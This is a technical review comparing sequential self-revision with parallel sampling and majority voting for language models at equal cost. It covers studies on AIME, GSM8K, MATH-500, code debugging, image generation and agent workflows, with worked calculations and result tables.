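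A small calculation shows how much repetition can cost. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time. Eight separate attempts include a right one with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98.3%. Now suppose that each later attempt repeats the previous answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. The chance that all eight are wrong is

0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6)⁷ = 0.335,

so coverage is only 66.5%. Each attempt, taken alone, is still right 40% of the time. But the chain contains only 2.4 fresh attempts on average.

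Another experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closest to showing this trade-off directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a chain of programs, then sampled several new programs in parallel from the end of it. A single new program was better if the model had seen more earlier ones. But when the researchers sampled several and used the hidden tests to pick the best, starting from the question alone worked better. Earlier attempts therefore improved the average program but reduced variety. New information can offset this, since chains that received error messages from the hidden tests caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models.

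### What the attention maps show

Gu and colleagues also examined Qwen3-14B's attention maps for signs of copying. These maps show how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. Some parts of a network, called induction heads, attend to what followed an earlier passage similar to the current one, which helps the model continue in the same way. The maps show diagonal stripes linking the new solution to matching positions in the earlier ones. The stripes appear whether the earlier solutions are right, wrong or mixed, and whether there are one, three or seven of them.

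The maps show where the model's attention went as it wrote, but they don't show that this caused it to miss better solutions. A model that reached the same solution for good reasons might well produce the same stripes. The researchers did not switch off any induction heads to test whether the model would then explore more, and they show maps for only one model.

The behavioural evidence is stronger, but it has limits too. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and repeating the chains doesn't make those questions more representative. Gu and colleagues published their work in April 2026 but finished it before September 2025, so the models are well over a year old.

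Chains of revisions did beat separate samples for Snell and colleagues, but they had trained their reviser on wrong answers followed by a right one, so it may have learned to move away from whatever it saw. Gu and colleagues only prompted their models. The narrowing may therefore be something training can change, rather than an unavoidable effect of seeing an earlier attempt.

### Making a model think for longer

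Reasoning models also re-examine earlier steps within a single chain of thought, often after writing a word like "Wait". In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) expected this kind of sequential computation to work better than parallel sampling, because later steps can build on earlier ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Gemini model, and controlled the length of its reasoning with a method called budget forcing. The program inserts an end marker to cut the reasoning short, or extends it by replacing the marker with "Wait" whenever the model generates one. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", continues after "Wait", and corrects the count to three.

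Extending the thinking raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The gain levelled off at about six "Waits", and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also report that voting could not match their model. But the votes came from the original Qwen model, which lacked the extra training, so the comparison is better evidence of the training's effect than of any difference between sequential and parallel computation.

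Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that accuracy rises with thinking length in *s1* mostly because the shorter runs were cut off. A model that has to answer before it has finished gets more questions wrong, so accuracy rises up to the model's natural stopping point even if thinking past that point doesn't help. When Wu extended the thinking, the results were erratic. On two problems where the *s1* model kept changing its answer, it solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two.

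Wu also added "Wait" twice to the answers of four other models on AIME 2024, with these results in per cent, averaged over two or three runs:

| Model | First accuracy | Accuracy after two "Waits" | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" | Answers unchanged by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.3 | 15.6 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15.6 | 18.9 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
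| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

The last model was usually right, so keeping most of its answers was reasonable, but it also kept at least 19 of its 20 wrong ones. Its figures correspond to 90 answers, only one of which changed after the first "Wait". DeepSeek-V3's second continuation matched its first word for word in 86.7% of cases. Raising the temperature to about 2 made the text more varied but substantially lowered accuracy for three of the models. The distilled model still kept 96.7% of its answers.

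### Why longer chains stop helping

The same model can write chains of very different lengths for the same question, even without forcing. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, drew five solutions to each question from DeepSeek-R1, three of its distilled versions and two other open reasoning models, QwQ and LIMO. The longest solution was on average about twice as long as the shortest, but no more likely to be right. On questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, the right solutions were shorter on average than the wrong ones for every model and benchmark.

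Longer solutions also contained more "Waits", in close to a straight-line relationship. This alone doesn't show that looking back does harm, since a model may write "Wait" more often because an attempt is already going badly. Zeng and colleagues therefore made the models continue their solutions to 90 AIME questions 40 times, starting each continuation with "Wait" or "Alternatively". The outcome differed by model:

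| Model | Revisions that kept a wrong answer | Accuracy over 40 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 72% | Rose, then fluctuated |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 70% | Rose, then fluctuated |
| LIMO | 54% | Rose, then fluctuated |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 58% | Fell |
| QwQ | 32% | Fell |

Changes from wrong to right stayed below 10% throughout. Most continuations achieved nothing because of repetition, but repetition doesn't explain which models got worse. QwQ abandoned wrong answers more readily than any other model, yet it lost accuracy because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Exploring new answers can therefore lower a model's accuracy if it can't tell which answers to keep.

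For the same number of tokens, ten separate solutions also gave higher coverage than the 40 continuations, for both QwQ and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. Zeng and colleagues used the difference in length to improve voting. Their rule scores each answer as c / log(l), where c is its number of votes and l is the average length of the solutions behind it. The logarithm keeps the effect of length small, so an answer with four votes and an average length of 4,000 tokens beats one with five votes only if the second averages more than about 32,000 tokens. With 16 solutions to each AIME question, the rule changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.2 points compared with ordinary voting. It was more useful with two solutions, where a vote can't settle a disagreement, and raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 59.8% to 62.2%.

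Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used forced "Waits" to lengthen the thinking of three small distilled models, and found that accuracy rose and then fell. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average thinking grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. That many tokens would cover about 41 separate attempts of the original length, and using them that way, with a vote, raised accuracy by about 10 points. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites a similar inverted U in earlier work on chain-of-thought length.

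To explain the curve, Ghosal and colleagues suppose that longer thinking spreads the model's answers more widely. In their simplified model, answers lie along a line and follow a bell curve with variance σ_π². The reward is another bell curve, with variance σ_r², and d is the distance between the two centres. The expected reward is

exp(−d² / 2s) / √(2πs), where s = σ_r² + σ_π².

With d = 2 and σ_r² = 1, the expected reward is 0.054 when the answers have no spread, 0.121 when σ_π² is 3, and 0.088 when it is 15. Some spread helps the answers reach the rewarded region, but too much puts many of them outside it. The expected reward is highest when σ_π² is d² − σ_r². If d is smaller than σ_r, any spread lowers the reward.

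Ghosal and colleagues tested this explanation by sampling several final answers after each "Wait". On GSM8K, entropy, a measure of how much those answers vary, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as average thinking grew to 6,136 tokens. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a chain of thought that breaks down into loops could also make the final answers more varied and less accurate. They call the early gains an illusion because they attribute them to more varied answers rather than better reasoning, although the model did answer more questions correctly in those experiments.

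The greater spread does not necessarily contradict what Gu and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Ghosal and colleagues measured how uncertain the final answer was after one line of thought, while Gu and colleagues compared successive written solutions. A model could keep returning to the same few approaches while becoming less sure which answer to give. The smallest model on GSM8K also had to think for about 40 times its usual length, which is unlike an ordinary request to try again.

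### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied how models re-examine their answers when they aren't forced to. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five maths benchmarks. Another model marked every line that contained a possible final answer. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first possible final answer as reflection.

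More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though the hard ones had more to correct.

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, including those that followed a right answer and had nothing to repair, so it is not the rate at which models repair wrong answers. In small models that Kang and colleagues trained themselves, a wrong answer led directly to a right one about 4% to 6% of the time. Their definition also leaves out corrections that a model makes before it first reaches a complete answer. If it notices an arithmetic slip on the third line and fixes it, the eventual answer still counts as a first try. The study shows that second looks at finished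 answers rarely help, which is a narrower claim than that reasoning models rarely correct themselves.

Continuing to reason after a first answer can still help on hard problems. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first complete answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.8% to 65.0%.

They also tested what models learn from examples that contain a lot of reflection. They cut training examples off after one to six complete answers, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the longest examples gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Raising the share of examples that contained a real correction from none to all did not make the models better at correcting wrong answers. Reinforcement learning similarly raised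 first-answer accuracy in two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while reflection contributed an extra 0.3 and 0.1. These results fit what Kumar and colleagues found before they developed SCoRe.

### The case for chains

Separate attempts cannot build on one another. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 60 separate attempts will include a right answer only 5.8% of the time. But if the first attempt, though wrong, contained an idea that raised each later attempt's chance of success to 5%, at least one of the other 59 would succeed about 95% of the time. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, argue on these grounds that chains have more potential on problems that a model rarely solves. They accept that there was little evidence of chains realising that potential, and they blame what they call attractors, sets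 of similar answers that a chain rarely leaves once it has entered.

They looked for attractors as follows:

1. A language model summarises each answer in four sentences, and an embedding model turns the summary into a vector.
2. A clustering program groups similar answers.
3. The researchers count how often the chains move from one group to another.
4. They search for the smallest sets of groups that a chain leaves with a probability below 10% at each step, and that it enters from nearby groups with a probability above 90%.

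They applied this to three open models, three benchmarks of maths and game problems, and three methods. The methods were Self-Refine; the reasoning cache, which summarises the previous answer and writes a new one from the summary; and recursive self-aggregation, which keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading three of them. Across the 27 combinations, 53.8% of chains had entered an attractor by the fourth step, with a range from 23% to 89%.

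Many of those chains had settled on a right answer, as a chain should. To estimate the harm, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of chains from the same model and method on the same question. On one geometry problem, for example, one chain started with the right answer and kept it, while another got stuck on a false argument from its fourth step onwards. In 15.4% of the pairs where both chains ended in attractors, exactly one of the attractors contained only wrong answers. From this they calculate that escaping such attractors could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than one might expect from the 53.8% figure.

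Their remedy is to pick a model at random for every call, since one model may not get stuck where another does. They mixed GPT OSS 120B with two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The share of chains in an attractor by the fourth step fell by 21.2 points on average, compared with GPT OSS alone. Coverage over 60 answers, in per cent, was:

| Method | Models | IMO-AnswerBench | AMO-Bench-P | Reasoning Gym Games |
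|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | GPT OSS | 82.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| Separate answers | Mixed | 82.0 | 62.8 | 77.3 |
| Reasoning cache | GPT OSS | 81.3 | 64.1 | 77.0 |
| Reasoning cache | Mixed | 84.3 | 64.9 | 79.3 |
| Self-Refine | GPT OSS | 84.3 | 62.4 | 80.7 |
| Self-Refine | Mixed | 86.3 | 65.0 | 77.3 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | GPT OSS | 80.0 | 66.7 | 79.0 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | Mixed | 87.2 | 70.0 | 81.3 |

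With GPT OSS alone, the chains covered about as many problems as separate answers did, so these results don't reproduce the clear deficit that Gu and colleagues found. With mixed models, the chains covered 3.3 points more on average than separate answers from the same mixture, but only about 1.9 points more than separate answers from GPT OSS alone, which is the stronger baseline. A second model's answer is outside information, so the gain doesn't show that a model can move away from its own earlier approach without help.

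In a case that Rance and colleagues picked by hand, GPT OSS kept giving the wrong answer, 17,424, to a problem about functions on whole numbers. Gemma often answered 132, which was further off but came from a different approach. When GPT OSS had to reconcile the two, it found an inconsistency in its own argument, tried 263, and then reached the right answer, 69,169. Two other ways of adding variety, rewording the question at every step and changing the temperature, did not clearly improve coverage.

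Mixing models also makes a chain more likely to abandon a right answer, and a constant mixture did not improve final accuracy. Rance and colleagues therefore had GPT OSS write about 83% of the answers at first and increased its share to 100% by the end. With recursive self-aggregation, this schedule raised accuracy by 2.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench and 2.3 on the games, at slightly lower cost than using GPT OSS throughout. They did not test frontier models.

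The method failed on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Chains got stuck less often on these puzzles to begin with, and GPT OSS alone covered more of them than the mixture. Rance and colleagues suggest that the stated goal of a maths problem or game lets a model convince itself that a wrong answer meets that goal. The puzzles show a few patterns without stating a rule, so the model has less to base such an argument on.

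## Which method wins at equal cost

Revision is worth using if it gives better results than the same computation spent another way, usually on a vote over several separate answers. Studies comparing the two have reached different results, partly because they measure computation differently.

### What to charge for

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, argued that a method deserves credit only if it beats a baseline with the same budget. They measured budgets in three ways: the number of model calls, the total tokens read and written, and the price,

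price = α₁ × tokens read + α₂ × tokens written,

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's charges per token.

These measures can differ widely, because a model may reason at length before giving a short reply. While developing SELF-POT, their October 2026 benchmark of extra computation, Yang and colleagues saw a model use 58,173 tokens to write a 255-character critique. Calls that picked one of several candidates used between 14,637 and 61,719 tokens. A study that counts only the answers leaves out all of these tokens.

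A model that revises also has to reread its earlier answers, while a model that writes separate answers rereads only the question. If a model writes k answers of a tokens each and rereads all the earlier ones before each new one, it rereads a × k(k − 1)/2 tokens. With eight answers of 500 tokens, it writes 4,000 tokens and rereads 14,000. At the peak rates that Yang and colleagues used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The writing then costs 0.48 cents and the rereading adds 0.42 cents, nearly doubling the bill. If the provider has stored the earlier text and charges its cached rate of $0.006 per million, the rereading costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

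None of these measures includes waiting time. A program can draw sixteen separate answers at once, but each revision can start only after the previous answer is finished.

### The first equal-cost comparisons

Wang and colleagues allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, and used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Majority voting beat debate and Reflexion on four benchmarks and matched them on HotpotQA. This extended Huang and colleagues' 2023 result on debate. With six debaters, the first round is the same as a vote over six answers. The answers became less varied in later rounds, which also used more tokens because the debaters had to read one another's work.

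Reflexion did worst of the three. One likely reason is that GPT-4 flagged only 15.6% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and 2.9% on HotpotQA. Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when an oracle judged the attempts instead of GPT-4.

Another exception was Tree of Thoughts, a search in which the model proposes partial solutions and rates them. On Game of 24, it clearly beat voting when it used GPT-4, but did worse than voting when it used GPT-3.5. Rating accounted for most of the cost. When GPT-4 both proposed and rated the partial solutions, the search solved 76% of 100 puzzles for $159.87. When GPT-3.5 did the rating instead, the search solved 72% for $33.53.

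### Building a cost-matched voting curve

With 100 questions per benchmark and no confidence intervals, Wang and colleagues could not separate small differences from chance. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei charged for every token a model generated, including critiques and verdicts, and built the baseline as follows:

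1. Draw 16 separate answers to each question, and record the length and final answer of each.
2. Pick N of the 16 at random, take their vote and add up their tokens. Repeat this 200 times and average the results.
3. Do this for eight values of N from 1 to 16, which gives a curve of accuracy against cost.
4. Measure how many tokens the competing method used on average, and read the voting accuracy at that cost from the curve, using a straight line between neighbouring points.

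For example, three rounds of Self-Refine took seven calls and 1,784 tokens per GSM8K question with the smallest model. A separate answer took 297 tokens, so six could be generated with the same number of tokens. Voting with that many tokens scored 78.3%, and Self-Refine scored 72.0%. The true voting curve flattens as it rises, so it runs slightly above the straight lines, which means the comparison slightly favours the competing method.

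These are the differences from voting at equal cost, in percentage points. A dagger marks those that remained significant after a correction for the number of methods tested in the same column:

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 0 | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan first, then solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
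| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0† | −5.3† | −4.2 | −5.5† | −10.1† |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7† | −5.1 | −3.6† | −6.3† |
| Best of 8, chosen by the model | −7.7† | −8.1† | −4.9 | −14.1† | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did significantly worse. Under a stricter correction across all 36, only the two largest losses remain significant. All 18 comparisons in the last three rows are negative, and that consistency is stronger evidence than any single result. But Mirzaei put best-of-8 in this group only after correcting a scoring error, so the grouping was not fully planned in advance.

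Self-Refine lost because its revisions added almost nothing, not because they made answers worse on balance. In five of the six settings, it was exactly as accurate as a single answer at temperature 0, although it used about five or six times as many tokens. Voting raised accuracy by several points with the same number of tokens.

The main weakness of the experiment is its limit of 1,024 tokens per call. On MATH-500, some methods ran out of tokens before stating an answer in up to 16% of cases. This is a bigger problem for methods that return a single response than for voting, which can still produce an answer when a few responses are unfinished. Mirzaei therefore repeated the analysis on the problems for which every response had a readable answer. For the 7B model, this left 109 problems, on which best-of-8 beat voting by 2.7 points. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and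 was no longer significant. The excluded problems were the longer and harder ones, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

Counting input tokens would put the other methods further behind. To choose among eight solutions, the model has to read them all. When Mirzaei included those tokens, the 3B model's loss on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 points to 16.8.

### Choosing and counting on the same samples

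A more direct test removes the need to match costs. Mirzaei took the eight samples from which the model had chosen and counted their answers instead:

| Model and benchmark | Model's choice | Vote | Difference, points | Questions on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 | 30 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 | 55 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 | 17 |
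| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 | 48 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 | 8 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 | 24 |

The differences are statistically significant in the four comparisons below 7B but not in the two at 7B. The gap closes mainly because the larger model's answer matches the vote more often. When the 7B model's answer differed from the vote and exactly one of the two was right, the model was right in one of five cases on GSM8K and two of six on MATH-500. Those counts are too small to show whether an even larger model would beat the vote.

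The judging prompt also left the models no room to reason before choosing, because it told them to reply with only the number of the best solution. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time. GPT-4 judged Game of 24 solutions much better when Stechly and colleagues let it reason first, so these losses apply to quick choices rather than to self-judgement in general.

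### The Reflexion loop that never ran

The table includes two versions of Reflexion because the original often stopped after one answer. In this method, the model retries only if it judges its answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so Reflexion produced only one answer and a short verdict each time. It looked competitive only because it used few tokens and Mirzaei compared it with a baseline that used similarly few. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions.

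Mirzaei then wrote a version that always retries three times. It fell below the voting curve in all six settings. These results are evidence against compulsory retrying, not against Reflexion as Shinn and colleagues designed it. Studies of self-revision should also report how often a revision took place, because readers can't tell from accuracy alone whether a revision loop works or never starts.

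### Why chains won in *The Sequential Edge*

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, with three, six or nine answers per question. Chains of revisions beat separate answers in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest lead was 46.7 points, on AIME 2025 with six answers per question, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% in a chain and 30.0% by voting.

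The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Mirzaei | Sharma and Chopra |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters and above |
| Revision prompts | Criticise the solution, then write an improved one | "Wait, continue your analysis", then review it |
| Answer returned by a chain | The last | A weighted vote over all of them |
| Limit per call | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
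| Meaning of equal cost | Same number of generated tokens, as measured | Same maximum number of tokens |

The voting rule explains little of the difference. Sharma and Chopra weight each answer by 1/H, where H is the model's average uncertainty (entropy) over the tokens in that answer's reasoning. An answer with H = 0.2 gets a weight of 5, enough to outvote two matching answers with H = 0.5, which get a weight of 2 each. Sharma and Chopra also report plain majority votes within the chains of six and nine answers. These still beat plain votes over separate answers in 24 of 30 cases, tie in three and lose in three.

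The 4,096-token limit on each answer is a more likely explanation. A separate attempt that reaches the limit before it has an answer contributes nothing to the vote. In a chain, the model is prompted to continue the unfinished work in the next call, so six calls act as one attempt with room for 24,576 tokens. The size of the leads fits this account. On the two AIME exams, which call for long solutions, chains led by an average of 32 points for the two Qwen3 models and 9 points for the other three. On GPQA Diamond, the average lead was 4.5 points.

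Other figures in the paper complicate this explanation. When Sharma and Chopra varied the total budget for Qwen3-30B on GPQA Diamond from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, the chains stayed ahead by 6.6 to 8.9 points. Their efficiency figures also imply that six answers used only about 4,300 tokens in total, so few would have reached the limit. However, the efficiency figures list an average accuracy of 58.7% for chains of six, compared with 69.4% in the main results. Four of the main AIME scores are also higher than any of the seven voting rules produced in the detailed results, two of them by 10 points. These inconsistencies make it hard to tell how large the advantage is.

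The budgets also don't count the tokens the model rereads. If each of six steps used its full allowance and the model reread all the earlier steps each time, it would reread 61,440 tokens, two and a half times as many as it wrote. The result still shows that continuing an attempt can be much better than restarting it under a tight limit, but it is weaker evidence that a model gains from reviewing an answer it has already finished.

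### Eight samples, 104 calls

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines parallel sampling with revision. The model generates eight answers and revises each one in four rounds. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A vote over the eight final versions decides the answer. This takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls, compared with eight for a plain vote over eight answers.

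The method raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for all four models, but it also used far more computation. Bilal and colleagues estimate computation as twice the number of parameters times the tokens read and written, summed over all calls. They report how much more their method used than a single answer and than a vote over eight. If a single answer costs an eighth as much as the vote, those two differences determine the total:

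| Model | Vote over 8 | Refinement | Computation relative to the vote | Separate answers for the same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% | 6 times | About 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% | 34 times | About 270 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% | 21 times | About 170 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 24.9% | 23 times | About 190 |

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the methods at equal budgets. They report the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but this is positive whenever a more expensive method does better at all, so it can't show whether a larger vote would have gained more. A larger vote might still have been less accurate, since Brown and colleagues found that voting levels off at around 100 samples.

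Much of the most striking gain may come from repairing weak first answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% with voting to 58.0% with refinement. Mirzaei's instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 44.1% with one sample and 55.8% with a vote over 16, on 150 problems from the same benchmark, so the first answers in the refinement study were unusually weak. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique but kept the rewriting, their model still scored 55.6%, so the critique accounted for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained.

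### Images

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *UniT* that revision beats separate attempts at making images. They trained Bagel, a model that handles both text and pictures, on about 12,000 examples in which other models criticised and edited an image over several rounds. On a test of how well images follow instructions, four successive images matched the best of ten separate ones, so they calculate that separate attempts need 2.5 times as much computation as revision.

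That figure counts only images, leaving out the text the model writes to check each image in a chain and the separate model that picks the best of the independent images. Chen and colleagues argue that making images takes most of the time and that the choice of checker is arbitrary. The first point may well be true for this model, but supporting it requires a measured total. The choice of scorer also affects the result, because a poor one would make the independent images look worse than they are.

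Revision has an advantage with pictures that it lacks in a maths problem with one final answer. If a picture has the right dog and the wrong leash, an edit can change the leash and keep the dog, while a new picture may get both wrong. Training also mattered, because without it Bagel often described things that were not in its own pictures, and image quality fell quickly as the chain grew. The study therefore supports revision only for models trained to do it, on tasks where an answer can be partly right.

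### Four kinds of task, priced in dollars

SELF-POT has the most complete accounting of these studies. Yang and colleagues charged every call in dollars on 60 maths problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in a simulated set of apps, and 30 command-line tasks. Only two of their five low-cost models ran the revision method, because a full-length critique would not fit in the others' context windows. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the stronger of the two, solved these numbers of tasks, with the average cost per task in brackets:

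| Tasks | One attempt | Two attempts, simple rule | Three attempts, model chooses | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (60) | 46 ($0.051) | 47 ($0.098) | 52 ($0.176) | 48 ($0.096) |
| Programming (100) | 99 ($0.013) | 99 ($0.027) | 96 ($0.077) | 98 ($0.017) |
| Workflows (160) | 78 ($0.020) | 82 ($0.020) | 81 ($0.026) | 55 ($0.030) |
| Command line (30) | 3 ($0.307) | 3 ($0.363) | 3 ($0.438) | 0 ($0.204) |

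For workflows and command-line tasks, the two middle columns show a different method, in which the model drafted two and four plans, respectively, then chose one and carried it out once. The last column shows results with a review after every two steps.

The last two columns have the same maximum budget but very different actual costs, so they don't compare the methods at equal cost. For maths, we can roughly correct for this. A vote over three of Flash's answers solved 50 problems at $0.144 each. Linear interpolation between a single answer and that vote gives about 48 problems at $0.096, the same as revision achieved. On this small sample, revision was neither better nor worse value than voting.

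Revision hardly changed any results in maths or programming. Across both models, it corrected two of 68 wrong answers and made two of 252 right answers wrong. One correction replaced an answer that had run out of tokens, and one of the new errors came from a critique that had run out of tokens. Only the other correction and the other error came from a change in content.

On workflows, self-review reduced Flash's successes from 78 to 55 and raised the cost by half. Flash completed 11 tasks only with reviews and 34 only without them. The difference remained significant after a correction for all 44 comparisons in the study. Because the two conditions were separate runs, some results would have differed anyway, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such an imbalance. An agent's actions also change its surroundings, so a program can't undo a bad revision by returning to an earlier answer.

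On programming, choosing programs by testing them on the public examples yielded 453 correct programs out of 500, against 376 when the model chose. It also cut each model's bill by 12% to 49%, because it replaced the judging call. Yang and colleagues then tried consulting the model only when several programs tied on the examples. Ties were so common that the model still had to judge 465 of 498 cases, and this method produced 452 correct programs, one fewer than taking the first of the tied programs.

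In most of the model judge's losses, it returned no usable choice, and similar failures ruined many of the workflow runs. With MiniMax M2.5, 159 of 160 runs failed at the planning or choosing stage, so its low score can't be used to judge whether comparing plans helps.

On maths problems, letting a judge model reason at length before choosing an answer did slightly better than voting. If the judge failed, a program kept the first usable answer. This method was right on 186 of 292 sets of three answers, compared with 182 for voting. Chance could explain the difference, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. Together with Mirzaei's results, this suggests that a stronger judge with room to reason can match a vote but may not be worth the extra cost.

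A single attempt by a stronger model may be a better use of the money than either method. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the maths problems in one attempt at $0.103 each, which was more accurate and cheaper than a vote over three of Flash's answers. At half of Flash's peak price, that vote would cost $0.072, making it cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. A ranking by cost can therefore change with a provider's prices, even if the answers stay the same.

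### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

No study so far has separated the value of seeing an earlier answer from the effects of extra length, a better selection rule and failed submissions. A comparison that did so would keep the following the same for both methods:

- **The model and the first answers.** Each chain should start from one of the separate answers, so that neither method benefits from a luckier or better-prompted start.
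- **Room to finish.** The token limit should be high enough for nearly every separate attempt to reach an answer. A further test should give a single attempt as many tokens as a whole chain, to measure the effect of length alone.
- **The selection rule.** Both methods should use the same vote, and then the same external tests where tests exist. If a later call returns nothing usable, the program should keep the last usable answer.
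- **The bill.** Researchers should charge for every token read or written, including critiques and judgements, and report prices with and without caching. They should measure several budgets, so that each method has its own curve of accuracy against cost.

The sample of questions also needs to be larger. With 150 questions, the typical uncertainty in Mirzaei's experiment was about five points either way. Reducing it to two points would take roughly 1,000 questions, and measuring the variation between samples of answers would take repeated runs.

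If chains still did better under these conditions, the earlier answers would have to be helping. If their advantage disappeared once separate attempts had enough tokens to finish, the token limit would explain most of the large gains in *The Sequential Edge*.

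## What tests, tools and stronger checkers add

A software test can help a model notice an error, find it and decide when to stop revising. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but in a test it returns 0 for the list −3, −1. The failure shows that the program is wrong. The input and output suggest where the error is, since the program probably starts with 0 as the largest number so far. The model can stop revising once the program passes every test.

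Like an oracle label, a reliable pass-or-fail verdict reduces the damage rate to zero. The details of the failure can also raise the repair rate. But a program can use the same verdict to pick out a right answer from fresh samples. Let p be the chance that a new attempt at a given question succeeds, and r the chance that a revision of a failed attempt does. With k attempts and a perfect test, the chances of success are

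- Fresh samples: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- Revision: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)^(k−1)

Revision beats fresh sampling only if r, the chance that a revision fixes a failed attempt, is greater than p, the chance that a fresh sample succeeds. If p is 30%, five fresh samples succeed 83.2% of the time. A chain of five attempts succeeds 71.3% of the time if r is 20%, and 90.9% if r is 40%. Both chains do much better than a single answer, so comparing them only with a single answer doesn't show whether revision beats fresh sampling.

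### Verdicts and error messages

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, explain it or read its test results, and then fix it. The models had up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took three or fewer. On the TransCoder benchmark, models translated C++ functions into Python and saw all ten tests for each function. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, they saw one of the three tests for each problem.

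Their results separate the value of a verdict from the value of an error message. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model and benchmark | First program | Model judges its own program | Tests run, model learns only the verdict | Tests run, model sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 88.8 |
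| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
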